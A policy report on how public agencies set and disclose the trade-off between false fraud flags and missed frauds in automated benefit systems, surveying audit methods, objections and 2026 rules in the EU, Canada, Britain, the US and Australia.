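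An agency that buys an AI agent to handle claims can't rely on published tests either. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) used a language model to help analyse 1,304 papers on tests of such agents. They looked for tests that used realistic, connected tasks from the public sector and measured cost and fairness, but none met all their criteria. By cost they meant the expense of running the agent, so even a test that met every criterion might not show how the agent trades false positives against false negatives.

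To estimate how many frauds the system misses, investigators have to check a random sample of the claims it passed. The plausible range would be very wide with 1,000 checks and would still run from about 650 to 1,380 missed frauds with 3,000. Doing 3,000 checks would take nearly as much work as investigating the flagged claims, but an agency could spread them over several years if its methods stayed the same. About 99 of every 100 people checked would be honest, so officers should use existing records where they can and keep paying everyone during the checks.

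The agency should publish both error rates, along with the number of open cases and the uncertainty in the estimate of misses. An outside reviewer, such as a national audit office, should be able to see the unpublished settings and repeat the calculations. Otherwise the public has to trust the agency's claim that the software uses the documented threshold.

Published rates don't help a claimant prove that her own flag was a mistake. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) notes that a person who is told that her risk score is 0.73 can't check the score or test what would have changed it. He collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 19 countries. In the cases that had ended, people who obtained some evidence about the system won or secured a substantial settlement in 101 of 109, while those who obtained none did so in 1 of 11. Stewart warns that this gap almost certainly reflects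 which cases reach court, so it doesn't show that access to evidence causes success. Another limitation is that he coded all the cases himself.

### Objections

Fraudsters might use published information to avoid detection. A fraudster who knows that the threshold is 12.5 percent knows how suspicious a claim can look before it is flagged, but not what makes it look suspicious. The agency can publish the ratio and the error rates while showing its indicators only to the outside reviewer. The danger is greater with Stewart's proposed right to submit altered versions of one's own case and see whether the result changes, because fraudsters could learn from the same tests. Stewart suggests that licensed representatives should run the tests in high-risk areas. Random checks help a little because any claim might be checked, but a 1 percent chance of a check is a weak deterrent.

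An agency with a fixed ratio can still react quickly in an emergency, because the number of flags can change while the ratio stays the same. If a fraud ring raised the share of fraudulent claims from 2 to 6 percent, a recalibrated model with the same ratio of 7 would flag about 11,900 claims instead of 3,400, and catch 4,350 of the 6,000 frauds. The agency would need more investigators, but it wouldn't have to give less weight to the harm of flagging honest people. If ministers want a different ratio at once, the document can allow a temporary one that expires after, say, 60 days unless they publish their reasons and renew it.

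The software needs one threshold, and any threshold implies some ratio, so leaving the ratio out of the document only makes it harder to dispute. Critics may also say that a ratio of 7 is more precise than a moral judgement can be. Including the range of 5 to 10 partly addresses this objection by showing how uncertain the judgement is.

The hardest objection is that a minister whose name is on the document may fear being blamed for the next fraud scandal, and so choose a high ratio to protect herself or refuse to sign at all. Publishing the expected errors in advance gives her some protection, because she can point out that parliament knew the agency expected to miss 980 frauds. That defence will be weaker in child protection, where few politicians would want to publish an expected number of deaths.

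### Legal requirements in December 2026

None of the main rules in the European Union, Canada, Britain, the United States or Australia explicitly requires an agency to state its error-cost ratio. The European Commission's *AI Act* comes close. Its strictest duties cover "high-risk" systems, including some that it describes as giving access to essential public services. The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires the developer to keep a technical file that explains what the system optimises for, why its performance measures are appropriate and how accurate it is for particular groups. The file must also describe relevant changes the developer makes over the system's life. A developer could state the ratio there, but could instead write that the system optimises for accuracy.

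The European Commission's *Article 15* requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy and makes developers declare the figures in the instructions for use. It does not specifically require both error rates. The invented agency's system classifies 96.6 percent of claims correctly, so by accuracy alone it looks worse than a system that flags nobody.

Public bodies will also have to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. The European Commission's *Article 27* lists what the assessment must cover, including the groups likely to be affected, the specific risks of harm to those groups and the arrangements for complaints. It does not require an estimate of how many people the system will wrongly flag. The agency must report the results to a regulator and update the assessment when any of the listed elements changes.

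These duties were not yet in force in December 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as deciding on benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Most systems in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030. It is unclear whether lowering a threshold would count as a significant design change.

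The EU gave late technical standards as one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest were still unfinished. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and calls the July changes "more cosmetic than real". She would presumably think a compulsory error-cost document adds to that burden. But the invented entry fits on one page, and most of its figures come from tests a careful developer would run anyway.

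The Act also has a gap, because its definition of AI excludes programs that only carry out rules people have written. The definition would probably not have covered Robodebt's income averaging.

Canada already requires federal departments to publish an impact assessment before they put an automated decision system into use, under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risks and 41 about ways to reduce them. Systems at the second impact level or higher also need a peer review, according to the government's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. Departments must publish at least a summary of the reviewers' findings before launch, as the government's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains.

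The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive* also makes someone answerable by assigning the duties to the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme or another named senior official. Departments must update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functionality or scope changes. But a department that lowered a threshold could argue that neither had changed, and not update the assessment until the next scheduled review.

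Britain relies on disclosure through its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which has been compulsory for central government departments since 2024 under policy rather than statute. Departments publish a record of each tool that significantly influences decisions about the public, describing its purpose, owner, data and human oversight. A department can complete the record without stating what threshold the tool uses or how it weighs false positives against false negatives.

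In April 2025, the White House budget office, OMB, told US federal agencies to adopt minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. These include testing before use, impact assessments, monitoring for adverse effects and staff training, according to FedScoop. Agencies can grant waivers but must disclose them publicly, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. The approach has outlasted a change of president, and *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces the Biden and Trump administrations' rules to the same decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academics. The rules bind federal agencies, so they would not directly cover a state's own system such as MiDAS.

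Australia still had no general law on automated government decisions more than three years after the Robodebt royal commission recommended one. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* summarises a public consultation that ended in January 2025. In March 2026 the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* advised officials preparing legislation that provisions for automated decisions should include transparency requirements and safeguards. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that in July the government gave the Attorney-General the task of developing a framework.

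From 10 December 2026, a narrower Australian duty requires government agencies and larger businesses to state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions their computer programs make or help to make, and what kinds of personal information those programs use. The OAIC's *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026), from the country's privacy regulator, explains that "computer program" includes simple rule-based software, so agencies would have to disclose a scheme like Robodebt. But the duty gives people no individual notice and no right to contest a decision. Western Australia went further in July 2026 and required the bodies it regulates to notify people and let them ask for human intervention.

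Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a stricter federal bill in September. Chaney's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) lists the bill's main provisions as disclosure of where agencies use automation, human oversight of high-risk decisions and a fast right to review. OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) lists the bill as still before parliament, with no recorded votes.

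### Have these rules changed any thresholds?

There is no clear public evidence that any of these rules has moved a threshold. The EU's high-risk duties and Australia's disclosure duty could not have done so yet. Most of the American evidence concerns compliance. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt the minimum practices or stop using the systems concerned, and FedScoop asked 28 of them what they had done by then. Some, including the Labor Department and NASA, had met the requirements. Others had reclassified some of their systems, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline. An agency may reclassify a system to correct a mistake or to avoid the rules. Either way, the change does not show whether anyone reconsidered how to weigh the system's errors.

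Public disclosure has been too patchy to reveal a change in error costs. Freedom of information law requires Australian agencies to publish information about how they operate. In October 2025 the OAIC examined what 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions had published under that law. Only four disclosed that they automated decisions. Two more probably did, based on other sources, and the OAIC couldn't tell whether the remaining 17 did.

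Agencies that have corrected a system have usually done so under outside pressure. Court rulings ended all-or-nothing repayment in the Netherlands, and federal pressure ended automatic fraud findings in Michigan. In a recent Australian case, according to Chaney, staff were unable for most of a year to override an algorithm's decisions on older people's aged-care funding. She says the government relented only after complaints, an Ombudsman's investigation and a revolt in the Senate, and that staff may now correct a result only if it is "clearly incorrect".
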